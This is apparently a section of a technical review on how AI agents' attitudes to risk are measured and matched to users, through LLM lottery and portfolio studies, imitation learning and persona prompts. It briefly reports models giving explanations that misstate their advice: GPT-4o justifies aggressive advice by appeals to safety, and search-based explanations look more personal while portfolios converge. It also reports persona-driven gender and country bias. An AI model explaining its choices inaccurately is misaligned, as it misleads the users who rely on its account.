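The scale κ has the same role as β in the logistic choice rule. It cancels out of b, which is minus the ratio of the effect of R to the effect of μ. Because V changes in proportion to b, the method avoids the fault that Apesteguia and Ballester found when the logistic rule is combined with CRRA. A weakness of the formula is that its curve turns downwards at high returns, so with b = 0.011, a return of 60% counts as worse than one of 45%.

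For the seven models with public weights, one run per prompt gave the exact scores. The companies behind the other five don't reveal all the scores, so Buchanan and Foster ran each prompt 20 times on those models and estimated b from how often they chose each portfolio.

All twelve models were risk averse. With returns measured in per cent, their coefficients ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. By the formula, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is equivalent to a sure gain of 7.1% for Qwen and a sure loss of 1.3% for Ministral.

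These differences depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When Buchanan and Foster shortened the prompt to a list of figures, Ministral's coefficient fell to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a bigger change than the gap between the most and least cautious models under the original wording. A developer should probably measure a model's default risk attitude with several prompts similar to those the agent will receive, and treat the spread of results as part of the measurement.

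The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. However, the position of an option still influenced them. When the two portfolios involved a trade-off between risk and return, the seven open models chose the same label in 14% of cases after the portfolios swapped places. This rose to 42% when the portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards. These close choices distinguish one risk attitude from a slightly different one, so a test that uses only one order can give the wrong coefficient.

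The models' preferences between two portfolios also changed in strength when Buchanan and Foster added a third that was worse than both. An irrelevant option like this should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On their index, 1 means no change and 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third. Both Claude models averaged about 0.5, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 only 0.12. This could matter for shopping agents, because search results include many clearly inferior options.

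### Why one study found neutrality and the other caution

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested are older than the ones that were found to be risk neutral. GPT-4o was tested in both studies and was risk averse in both. Its average u in the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues was 0.17, equivalent to accepting 3.4 tokens in place of the coin flip for 20.

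The task probably matters too. The portfolio prompt states both expected returns, so a model can pick the higher one without any arithmetic, and the models that accepted a lower return were not failing at a calculation. The prompt also gives a measure of risk beside each return, and models are trained on a great deal of financial advice about weighing the two, which may make them more cautious. The pension scenario, which made even GPT-5.6 cautious, supports this explanation.

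Response format is a third possibility. Buchanan and Foster limited models to a single token with no reasoning, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues let the newest models reason before answering. But when Buchanan and Foster let four of their models reason, the coefficient fell by more than 40% in two and rose by about a quarter in the others. All four remained risk-averse on the portfolio task even with reasoning. Neither team gave the newest models that task, so the relative importance of model age, task and format is unknown.

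### A narrow band of the human range

Sun and colleagues compared six models with 100 people in three simulated jobs: flying a drone through hidden wind, ranking patients by urgency and dividing money between three assets. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. They fitted a curve of decision against perceived danger and measured risk attitude by the curve's average height.

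People ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models were all close to the human average. If that is right, a developer can't serve unusually cautious or bold users just by picking a different model. But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because six models would tend to span a smaller range than a hundred people even if both groups varied equally, and errors in measuring each person would widen the human range further.

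Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three jobs. The exception was Grok 4, which was the least cautious in the drone job and the most cautious in the other two, and Sun and colleagues find perfect agreement only when they leave it out. The drone results are also less reliable than the rest, because participants rated the danger after the flight, when collisions could have raised the rating. Even with a stable order, a developer would know only which model is more cautious, not what coefficient it will have in a new job.

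### Long agent tasks

Most of these tests supply the options and the odds, whereas an agent that spends an hour planning a trip has to find the options, estimate the odds and decide when to stop and ask the user. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so their results don't cover unlikely disasters, and they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does. Buchanan and Foster measured the preference a model has before it reasons, and leave open whether that preference lasts through a long chain of reasoning. The drone task of Sun and colleagues is the closest to agent work, with up to 100 moves in a flight, but the drone could move only up, down, left or right.

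Small risks also add up over a long task. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of a costly mistake at each of 50 steps will make at least one such mistake in about 40% of its tasks. A user might accept any one of those risks and still reject the total. The agent's certainty equivalent for a single coin flip does not show whether it would keep track of that total.

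## Imitation learning from a user's past decisions

In a log of someone's trades or bookings, each gain or loss changes the position from which the person makes the next choice. Imitation learning trains an agent on records like these, and developers can do it in two ways. *Behavioural cloning* predicts what the user would do in a given situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works out what the user was trying to achieve, and then plans for those aims. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward.)

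### Copying actions and inferring aims

To build a clone, the developer turns the record into pairs of a situation s and an action a, then trains a model π to give a high probability to the actions the user took. That means minimising

−[log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)].

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on a user's logged decisions does the same thing with text. If the user took the safe option seven of the ten times they faced the same situation, the loss is lowest when the clone takes it 70% of the time. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this as playing the expert's observed mix of actions. The clone therefore copies the user's inconsistency along with their preferences.

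Inverse reinforcement learning needs more information, because it has to compare what the user did with what they could have done. It looks for a reward function under which the user's actions earn at least as much, on average, as any alternatives. Many versions allow for mistakes by using something like the logistic choice rule.

| | Behavioural cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
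| Input | Situations and the user's actions | The same, plus the other options and the odds of each outcome |
| Objective | Predict the user's action | Find aims that make the user's actions the best available |
| Output | A probability for each action in each situation | A reward function, which a planner turns into actions |
| In a new situation | Extrapolates from similar situations | Plans afresh for the inferred aims |

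The two methods differ most in situations the record does not cover. In those situations, a simple clone that keeps a table of past choices has to pick at random, and a neural network may extrapolate in ways the developer cannot predict. Mistakes also compound, because one wrong action can lead to a situation the user would never have been in, where the clone has even less to copy.

Inferred aims should carry over better, since a user who wants steady growth presumably wants it from bonds as well as from shares. But the aims have to be inferred correctly, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes mistaken, and that a developer's list of relevant features always omits something the person cared about.

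### When a learner assumes risk neutrality

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the user maximises average reward. This assumption can be harmless for single choices. Suppose a user takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. A learner that can give each outcome any value might set $40 at 6.3, $100 at 10 and nothing at 0. The flip then averages 5, which is less than the 6.3 for the sure $40. The three assigned values are the square roots of the payoffs, so the learned reward is in fact a utility curve. An agent that used it would be suitably cautious in similar choices.

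This stops working if the developer fixes the reward at one point per dollar, as would be natural for a trading agent. The flip is then worth 50 points on average and the sure amount 40, so the learner can only model the user's choice as a mistake.

It also stops working when payoffs add up over several steps. For example, a user whose utility is the square root of their total winnings may choose differently when offered the same options again, if their total has changed in between.

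| Already holding | Utility of a sure $40 | Expected utility of the coin flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | √40 = 6.32 | ½√0 + ½√100 = 5.00 | Sure $40 |
| $100 | √140 = 11.83 | ½√100 + ½√200 = 12.07 | Coin flip |

The user switches to the coin flip once they hold more than $22.50. Their utility function does not change, but it is closer to a straight line at higher totals. A learner that gives $40 the same reward whatever the user already holds can fit both choices only by valuing the two options equally, and an agent with those values has no reason to prefer either.

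A clone also fails if its inputs omit the running total. Suppose each session begins with a coin flip that leaves the user with $100 or nothing, and the offer comes next. Half the records then show the user choosing the sure $40 and half show the user choosing the second flip, so the clone takes each option half the time, regardless of how much the user has.

| Total at the end of a session | User | Clone |
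|---|---|---|
| $0 | never | 12.5% |
| $40 | 50% | 25% |
| $100 | 25% | 25% |
| $140 | never | 25% |
| $200 | 25% | 12.5% |

The user and the clone both average $95 a session, so a developer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. But the clone leaves the user with nothing in one session out of eight, which never happens when the user decides. By the user's utility function, a session is worth a guaranteed $85 when the user decides and a guaranteed $78 when the clone does.

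The averages are equal because standard imitation methods match how often the expert takes each action in each situation, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. This guarantees the same average reward, but the spread of outcomes can still differ. In a 2025 workshop paper, *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that experts maximise average reward and ignore their own history. Behavioural economists have found that people do neither. Muni, Derman and colleagues show that standard methods cannot reproduce all the behaviour that is optimal for a risk-sensitive person, and they call for new methods.

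### Showing the clone the running total

One such method, which Lazzati and Metelli call risk-sensitive behaviour cloning, adds the running total to the description of the situation. It counts how often the expert took each action in each situation at each running total, rounded to keep the number of cases manageable. In the square-root example, the clone would have separate entries for $0 and $100, so it would copy both choices correctly.

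They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how well a clone matched an expert's spread of outcomes. This is the smallest average amount by which the clone's outcomes would have to shift to match the expert's. The distance between the user and the clone in the table above is $25. They tested on 50 randomly generated tasks with five steps, two situations and two actions, where each step gave a reward between 0 and 1. The table gives the average distance.

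| | 20 recorded sequences | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert uses history* | | | |
| Ordinary clone | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Clone with running total | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| *Expert ignores history* | | | |
| Ordinary clone | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Clone with running total | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

More data hardly helped the ordinary clone when the expert used history, because the information it needed was missing from every record. When the expert ignored history, the running total only split the data into smaller groups, so the ordinary clone did slightly better.

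Those tasks were tiny. In a larger one, with 300 situations and five actions, both clones were still off by about 0.17 after 10,000 sequences, and few users will ever produce that many. A developer who knows the odds of every outcome can do much better by planning directly to match the expert's spread of totals. In the larger task, 300 sequences were enough to estimate that spread to within 0.043, and an agent that planned to match the estimate would be off by at most 0.086.

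The experts in these tests were simulated and had random habits, so the results don't show how much history matters to real people. The method also requires a known payoff for every step, which an investment agent has in dollars but a restaurant-booking agent does not. An agent built on a language model could read the user's whole account history and work out the running total itself, though a developer would have to test whether it did.

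### Inferring a utility curve from behaviour

A clone that matches the user's behaviour in one task still has no explicit risk attitude to apply to the next. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, try to recover one. They assume that the user acts so as to maximise

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps and U is a utility function. The rewards describe the task and U describes the user's attitude to risk. Because U applies to the total and not to each step separately, the model allows choices to depend on the running total. If U is a straight line, it reduces to the usual risk-neutral model. Learning the rewards and U together is the harder and more useful problem, but they take the rewards as known and look only for U.

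Even if a developer knows exactly what the user does in one task, many curves usually remain possible. In the square-root example, suppose the developer knows the user's curve is in the CRRA family. The user takes the sure $40 when holding nothing, so the coefficient must be above 0.24, and takes the flip when holding $100, so it must be below 1.17 (the true value is 0.5). Agents with coefficients in that range would reproduce both choices, but for a user with no winnings they would value the flip at anything from zero to just under $40. Choices between certain outcomes are even less informative, because anyone who prefers more to less will pick the largest total, however cautious they are.

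Lazzati and Metelli proved that, in some tasks, two curves can explain everything the user does equally well but have no best plan in common once the odds or the payoffs change. They constructed these tasks as worst cases, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. The user's best choices under every possible set of odds and payoffs would identify the curve exactly, but no real record comes close to covering them all. Records from different tasks do narrow the range of curves, so a developer will probably learn more about a user from a hundred trades across a boom and a crash than from a thousand in a calm market.

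They developed two algorithms. CATY-UL tests a curve that the developer proposes:

1. Estimate from the records how often the user ended with each total.
2. Calculate the average utility of those totals under the proposed curve.
3. Calculate the highest average utility that anyone could achieve in the task under the same curve.
4. Accept the curve if the gap between the two is small.

In the square-root example, the user averages $95 a session, while always flipping the coin would average $100. A straight line therefore leaves a gap of 5%, while the square-root curve leaves none.

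TRACTOR-UL starts with a guess at the curve and repeatedly corrects it. In each round, it finds the best behaviour under the current curve and compares the resulting totals with the user's. It then lowers the curve at totals that this behaviour reaches more often than the user does, and raises it at totals that the user reaches more often. If it started from a straight line in the same example, it would raise the value of $40, which the user ends up with half the time, and lower the value of $100. Both changes make the curve represent a more cautious user.

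To see whether people behave as the model assumes, the researchers asked 15 lab members what they would do in a game with five steps and four levels. Higher levels paid more. At each step a player could stay put for a fixed payment, take double that payment with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or take nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Each participant chose an action for 33 combinations of level, step and winnings so far. Ten of the 15 made choices that depended on their winnings, which an ordinary clone could not reproduce.

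The researchers then measured how far each participant's expected utility fell short of the maximum under several utility curves. The average shortfall was 28% of the maximum under a straight line and 13% under a square-root curve, which they take as evidence for modelling risk aversion.

The comparison favours the square root, because a flatter curve makes every shortfall smaller. A sure €50 is 50% worse than a sure €100 by the straight line but only 29% worse by the square root. If we convert each participant's figures into certainty equivalents, the average shortfall is 28% for the straight line and about 23% for the square root, so the square root still fits better but loses much of its apparent advantage. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from poor planning, since few people can work out the best strategy for a game like this in their heads.

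The lab members also answered eight lottery questions, from which the researchers drew a personal curve for each member. These curves left an average shortfall of 22%, worse than the single square-root curve used for everyone, although the same distortion may affect this comparison. For two participants, all four curves that the researchers tried fitted to within 1%, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about their attitude to risk from their choices in the game.

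### People who distort the odds

A utility curve cannot represent every kind of caution. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the economist Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, as if it had more red balls than the second. When they are offered $10 for a black ball instead, they still prefer the first urn, as if it had more black balls. Both choices cannot be explained by how much people value winning $10 or winning nothing, because the distortion is in the probabilities.

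Their method extends one that Majumdar and colleagues introduced in 2017, among the earliest attempts at inverse reinforcement learning for people who are not risk neutral. It gives the user a set Q of possible odds and assumes that they judge each action by its worst expected cost within that set:

risk of an action = the largest value of E_q[cost] for any odds q in Q.

Suppose that following another car closely incurs a loss of 10 if that car brakes and no loss otherwise, while hanging back always incurs a loss of 4. If the car brakes 30% of the time, a risk-neutral driver follows closely, for an expected loss of 3. A risk-averse driver considers a set of possible braking probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected loss over that set. If the set goes up to 60%, this driver treats following closely as a loss of 6 and hangs back. The learner has to infer the set from the driver's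 choices. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, is one risk measure of this kind.

The researchers tested the method on ten people, who had to follow an erratic car in a driving simulator as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car accelerated, braked, changed lanes or carried on. The researchers trained the method on one minute of driving and tested it on another. For one very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the method predicted the distance between the cars about 22% more accurately than a risk-neutral model. The inferred odds gave extra weight to the chance that the leading car would brake.

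That extra weight may reflect a false belief about the odds rather than caution. The researchers did not tell participants the true odds, so the driver may have believed that the leader braked more than 30% of the time. The method deliberately combines aversion to risk with uncertainty about the odds. This is fine for predicting what a human driver will do next, but an assistant that knows the real odds should keep the user's caution and discard their false belief.

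Unlike the utility curve, the method also cannot explain a user whose choices depend on how much money they already have, such as one who takes the sure $40 with no money and the coin flip with $100 already in hand. By definition, adding a fixed sum to every outcome of an action changes its risk by exactly that sum, so existing money shifts the risk of every action equally and cannot affect the choice.

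### What a user's record leaves out

Options that the user never noticed can badly distort an estimate of their risk aversion. Suppose the square-root user, with no winnings, chooses the $100 coin flip over a sure $20. This choice is consistent with any CRRA coefficient below 0.57. But if the page also listed a sure $40 that the user never scrolled down to, a learner that counts it as rejected will estimate a coefficient below 0.24. The resulting agent would be less than half as risk averse as the user, whose coefficient is 0.5.

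A record of past decisions may contain no rare events. If one decision in 200 ends in a heavy loss, a record of 100 decisions has a 61% chance of containing no such loss, and therefore no example of how the user reacts to one. Imitation can also make rare disasters more common. GAIL, a popular imitation method, rewards an agent for behaviour that a second model cannot distinguish from the expert's. *RAIL* (2017) reports that agents trained with GAIL had more runs that went very badly than the experts they copied. It proposes adding a penalty on the worst runs, whatever the expert's own attitude to risk, which makes the agent safer but does not match it to anyone's risk preferences.

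Some choices reflect a constraint rather than a risk preference. A user who moves everything into cash may have become more cautious or may be paying a house deposit next month, and the trading log won't show the deposit. If shares rise by half, a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% cash becomes 69% shares, and a user who leaves it alone to avoid trading costs looks bolder than before. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) estimates risk aversion, sensitivity to trading costs and distaste for unethical investments together, so that it doesn't mistake one for another. It recovered all three from simulated investors. Real investors are harder to learn from because a learner can only allow for constraints that its developer has thought of.

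Mistakes are the most awkward problem, because the clone is trained to repeat them. The developer can remove occasional slips by making the clone always choose the most likely action, but this also removes variation that had a good reason. If the square-root user held nothing in 60% of the records, a clone that cannot see the total would take the sure $40 every time, even when the user held $100.

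Inverse reinforcement learning can treat a few odd choices as noise, but it will treat a regular mistake as a preference. For example, a user might panic and sell after every fall in the market. Only the user can say whether they regret those sales, but the method may infer a strong dislike of losses from them, and the agent will then sell even faster than the user did.

### Learning from real investors

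*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict what each of 80 people trading with pretend money would do the next day. Across 1,239 days of individual activity, no model reliably beat a simple rule predicting that people would carry on as they had recently. Predictions of whether someone would trade depended mainly on their recent trading, while predictions of which assets they would choose varied much more with the evidence the model received. The researchers conclude that the models pick up short-term regularities but not a stable way of making decisions. A person's attitude to risk would have to be part of that stable way of making decisions.

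A developer could easily miss this failure. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026) points out that a simulator may correctly predict that an investor will trade and still get the assets or the reasons wrong. Participants in the study therefore rated how well an explanation of one of their own decisions fitted their usual strategy and, separately, their reasons on that occasion. A developer who wants to match a user's risk attitude needs a similar check, since an agent that trades on the right days can still buy assets that are far too risky for the user.

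Pooling many people's records would provide more data but can remove what makes each person different. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) blends several trading strategies into one artificial expert, giving more weight to those that performed better. It trains an agent to imitate this expert, then trains the agent further on market returns, with a limit on how far the value of its holdings may fall from its peak. The agent outperformed standard trading rules and other learning methods. But the limit and the blend determine how cautious the agent is, so clients with different risk preferences would get the same agent.

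An adviser already working for someone can collect better evidence than an old log provides. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) proposes an automated adviser that suggests an investment, has the client score it, and updates its estimate of the client's risk aversion before the next suggestion. The adviser treats each score as the probability that the client would accept the advice. The paper proves that if the client has CARA preferences, the adviser can identify their current risk aversion after enough rounds, even if the scores are noisy. Real clients may not have CARA preferences, as Holt and Laury's subjects did not.

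## Prompts, personas and preset risk profiles

A user with no useful record of past decisions can still tell an agent how much risk to take. Prompting puts this information in the model's input without changing its weights, so it takes little compute and works immediately. But the model has to translate the user's instructions into a choice, and vaguer instructions leave more open to interpretation.

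| What the prompt contains | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction | "Book me a flight, and be cautious" | Which risks the user has in mind, and how much time or money to give up to avoid them |
| A persona | "The user is a 58-year-old accountant" | What attitude such a person probably has, and how strong it is |
| A rating | "Willingness to take risks: 3 out of 10" | What each point on the scale means as a trade-off |
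| A utility function | "Maximise expected utility under CARA, with α = 0.01 per dollar" | The options, the odds, a dollar value for each outcome, and the arithmetic |
| Earlier conversation | The user keeps asking what could go wrong | Whether the questions show caution at all, and if so how much |

Only the utility function specifies how cautious the model should be, and it works only if the model can do the calculation. Few users could supply the risk-aversion coefficient, so the developer would have to estimate it from other evidence. Outside finance, the right amount of caution is again unspecified, because the formula doesn't include, for example, how bad it would be for the user to miss a flight.

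A risk rating must be converted into a measure of risk aversion before it can determine a choice. Dohmen and colleagues' published formula converts a rating of 3 into a CRRA coefficient of about 1.8, but a model given only the rating might use a very different coefficient.

Learning risk preferences from conversation takes the least effort from the user but requires the most inference by the model. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent might infer general risk aversion from frequent questions about worst cases, but the user might equally be preparing for a large risk they have already decided to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues knew of no research on how risk attitudes show up in ordinary language.

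### The right direction and the wrong amount

Wang and colleagues used the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-item personal finance questionnaire, to test direct instructions. In one item, a game-show contestant chooses between $1,000 in cash (1 point), a 50% chance of $5,000 (2 points), a 25% chance of $10,000 (3 points) and a 5% chance of $100,000 (4 points). Total scores range from 13 to 47. They wrote neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, with five phrasings of each, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

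| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Every model moved in the right direction. The two "Instruct" models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, moved furthest.

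To match a user, a prompt must also shift the model's risk preferences by the right amount. Suppose a mildly cautious user scores 21. Without any instruction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is about two points too bold for this user, but a cautious prompt makes it five points too cautious. The prompt improves the match only for users who score below 19.3, halfway between the model's two scores. The scale's "below-average" band runs from 19 to 22, so most scores in it are closer to the model's default than to its cautious setting. Wang and colleagues call the effect of prompting "qualitative rather than quantitative". A softer instruction, such as "be slightly cautious", might come closer, but a developer would have to measure each phrase's effect on each model.

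A model's questionnaire score is also a poor guide to how it will choose between gambles. With the neutral prompt, all six models scored in the scale's "average" band, but Wang and colleagues found that different families of utility curve fitted different models' lottery choices. The best curve predicted 94% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices but only 60% of the DeepSeek model's.

Wang and colleagues are wrong to describe the average scores as risk-neutral. In the game-show item, a risk-neutral contestant would choose the 5% chance of $100,000, because it has the highest average payoff ($5,000), and would therefore earn the maximum score for risk-taking.

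### The same words in different models

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models a questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, with five questions on risk tolerance and two on how long the person plans to invest. They changed one phrase in the prompt at a time and ran each version 100 times. The table gives average risk scores, where a higher score means more willing to take risks.

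| The prompt describes the investor as | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below average in wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above average in wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
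| Having no investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Having professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

All three models distinguished clearly between risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking investors, but they all gave an inexperienced investor a lower score than a risk-averse one. This is partly because the questionnaire's risk questions include one about investment knowledge and one about the investments a person has owned, so beginners lose points whatever their attitude to risk. An agent that relied on the score would treat a risk-seeking beginner as risk-averse.

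The persona wording also changed answers that have nothing to do with risk tolerance. GPT-4o planned to invest for longer as a risk-seeking investor than as a risk-averse one, while Gemini planned to invest for a much shorter time and Llama's plans hardly changed. A developer who moves a working prompt to another model could therefore unknowingly change how long the agent expects to hold an investment. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may respond differently, which is another reason to repeat the test after every change of model.

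### Inferring an attitude from a persona

When the prompt describes a person but leaves out their attitude to risk, the model has to infer it. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested this in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* with 400 short biographies written by another language model. Half described men and half women, aged 20 to 60. One describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who is interested in day trading. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, read the biographies and did three tasks of increasing difficulty.

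The easiest task was to label each person risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama labelled 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. It labelled 24.5% of the men risk-averse, compared with 94.5% of the women. The share labelled risk-averse also rose with age, from 54% in the youngest group to 72% in the oldest.

Liu and colleagues count this as a success because surveys find the same pattern in people, but the models exaggerate it. In the German survey, a randomly chosen woman was more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 39% of the time. The figure is 15% using Llama's labels and 12% using OLMo's, counting ties as half. The biographies may account for some of the exaggeration, since the model that wrote them could have given the men riskier jobs and hobbies.

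In the next task, the models split $10 between a fund of American shares and government bonds for a month. Llama put an average of $6.33 into shares for the men and $5.11 for the women. When the prompt gave average returns from past recessions, it put in less, $4.43 for the men and $3.19 for the women. The gap between men and women is much smaller than the labels suggest. Llama had called nearly all the women risk-averse, but it still put about half their money into shares when the prompt didn't include the recession returns.

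The hardest task measured certainty equivalents. One gamble paid $200 with probability 0.3 and $100 otherwise, and the model had to accept or reject each of seven sure amounts between $100 and $200. The researchers fitted the answers with *prospect theory*, a model by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that treats gains and losses separately:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

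An α below 1 means a person is risk-averse about gains, and a λ above 1 means they give losses extra weight. The theory also adjusts the probabilities.

The differences between personas disappeared. Llama's average α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, which makes both groups risk-seeking. Without the adjustment to the probabilities, both would value the $100 coin flip at about $57, with a difference of only 4 cents. OLMo's answers were nearly risk-neutral about gains for every persona. The list of sure amounts was coarse enough to hide small differences, because someone who values the gamble at $127 gives the same answers as someone who values it at $140. But a difference as large as the one in the labels should still have appeared.

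Liu and colleagues then tried to fix this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They paired each biography with one statement that fitted its label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and one that did not, and trained the models to prefer the fitting statement. They tested the trained models on new personas, such as Emma, an accountant who is cautious about both gains and losses.

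For Emma's group, training raised Llama's λ from 0.32 to 0.55 and lowered its β from 1.19 to 1.12, while α barely moved, from 1.220 to 1.212. All three changes are in the right direction, but the trained model is still far from cautious. Its curve assigns a value of 265 to a gain of $100 and −97 to a loss of $100, so it would accept a coin toss to win or lose $100 of Emma's money. Training did not harm Llama's general ability, as its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.679 to 0.680.

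The training labels came from the first task, in which both models had labelled at least 90% of the women risk-averse. Training on these labels could therefore build the stereotype into the weights.

In the version published in November 2025, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) add a metric, the Risk Disparity Score, to judge whether a model's answers show the right level of risk aversion for the persona. They again find that models do reasonably well on simple tasks and worse on complex ones. They also tested in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt. In their abstract, they report that DPO improved the parameters for losses but mention no gain from examples. Wang and colleagues also had little success with examples, and found that putting lottery choices in the prompt gave unstable results.

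Other work confirms that personas affect risk-taking in ways a developer may not intend. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that a persona's personality, especially its openness to experience, changed how much risk several models took. The effect was inconsistent in less advanced models and absent in distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger one. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) found that models' estimates of a client's risk appetite changed with the client's country or gender, which should have made no difference. GPT-4o gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. Leaving such details out of the prompt would reduce the problem, though a model may still infer them from a name.

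### When the stated attitude outweighs everything else

A client's profile often contains both personal details and a stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' details, and calculated what share s of the predictive weight each detail carried. They summarised the shares with an index of concentration:

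FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k².

The index is 1 if a single detail carries all the weight. It was 0.78 for the amount GPT-4o put into shares, about the same as if one detail carried 88% of the weight. The client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, and income carried very little. The largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight more evenly.

Cho and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and its risk score rose from 13 to 30 as the investor's wealth increased. The tasks differed, but together the results suggest that the model uses wealth to infer a client's attitude to risk when it has no better information, and largely ignores wealth once the client has stated that attitude.

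The simplest textbook model of investing gives some support for relying on the stated attitude. In that model, a person with CRRA preferences and no wages should keep the same fraction of their wealth in shares at every age and level of wealth. But real clients have wages, bills and deadlines. Someone who calls themselves aggressive but needs the money for a house next year can't wait for the market to recover from a fall. Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is correct for a client, but they object to any rule that depends almost entirely on one input, because legal standards for investment advice require an adviser to consider the client's full circumstances.

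Web search only partly helped, cutting GPT-4o's concentration index by 65% for cash and savings but raising it by 16% for shares. It also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. For the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, the average overlap between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means identical portfolios. Yet when two other AI models compared Nano's explanations for 100 clients, they found the ones written after a search more relevant to the client 87% of the time. A user who judged the advice by its explanation would therefore think it had become more personal, even though the portfolios had become more alike.

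### Instructions that spread, mislead or disappear

Models can apply an instruction too widely. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for risk, because people's attitudes vary between areas of life. A user who asks an agent to be careful with their savings may find that it also books long layovers. It helps if the user names the area, and it helps more if they also name a price, as in "I would pay up to $30 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of missing this flight", which specifies how much caution they want and where.

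Prompting also requires users to know their own attitude to risk and describe it accurately. If they are wrong about themselves, as many of Holt and Laury's subjects were about large cash stakes, a model that follows their instructions will still take the wrong amount of risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent should check its instructions against concrete choices, for example by asking a cautious user whether they would prefer a longer layover with less chance of a delay.

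The wording of a prompt can affect the advice a model gives, even when users know what they want. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which 1,000 people wrote their own requests for financial advice. The models' long-term advice was generally good, but its quality varied substantially with the prompt.

An instruction can also get lost. If the user starts a new conversation, or an agent hands part of a task to another agent without passing on the user's request for caution, the model returns to its default attitude to risk. The developer can prevent this by adding the instruction to every request or training it into the weights. Even when the instruction remains in the prompt, new material can distract the model from it. In the study by Ross and Lo, GPT-4o searched the web while advising a client with an aggressive risk profile, then justified its advice by appealing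 to safety and low risk.

### Five preset classes

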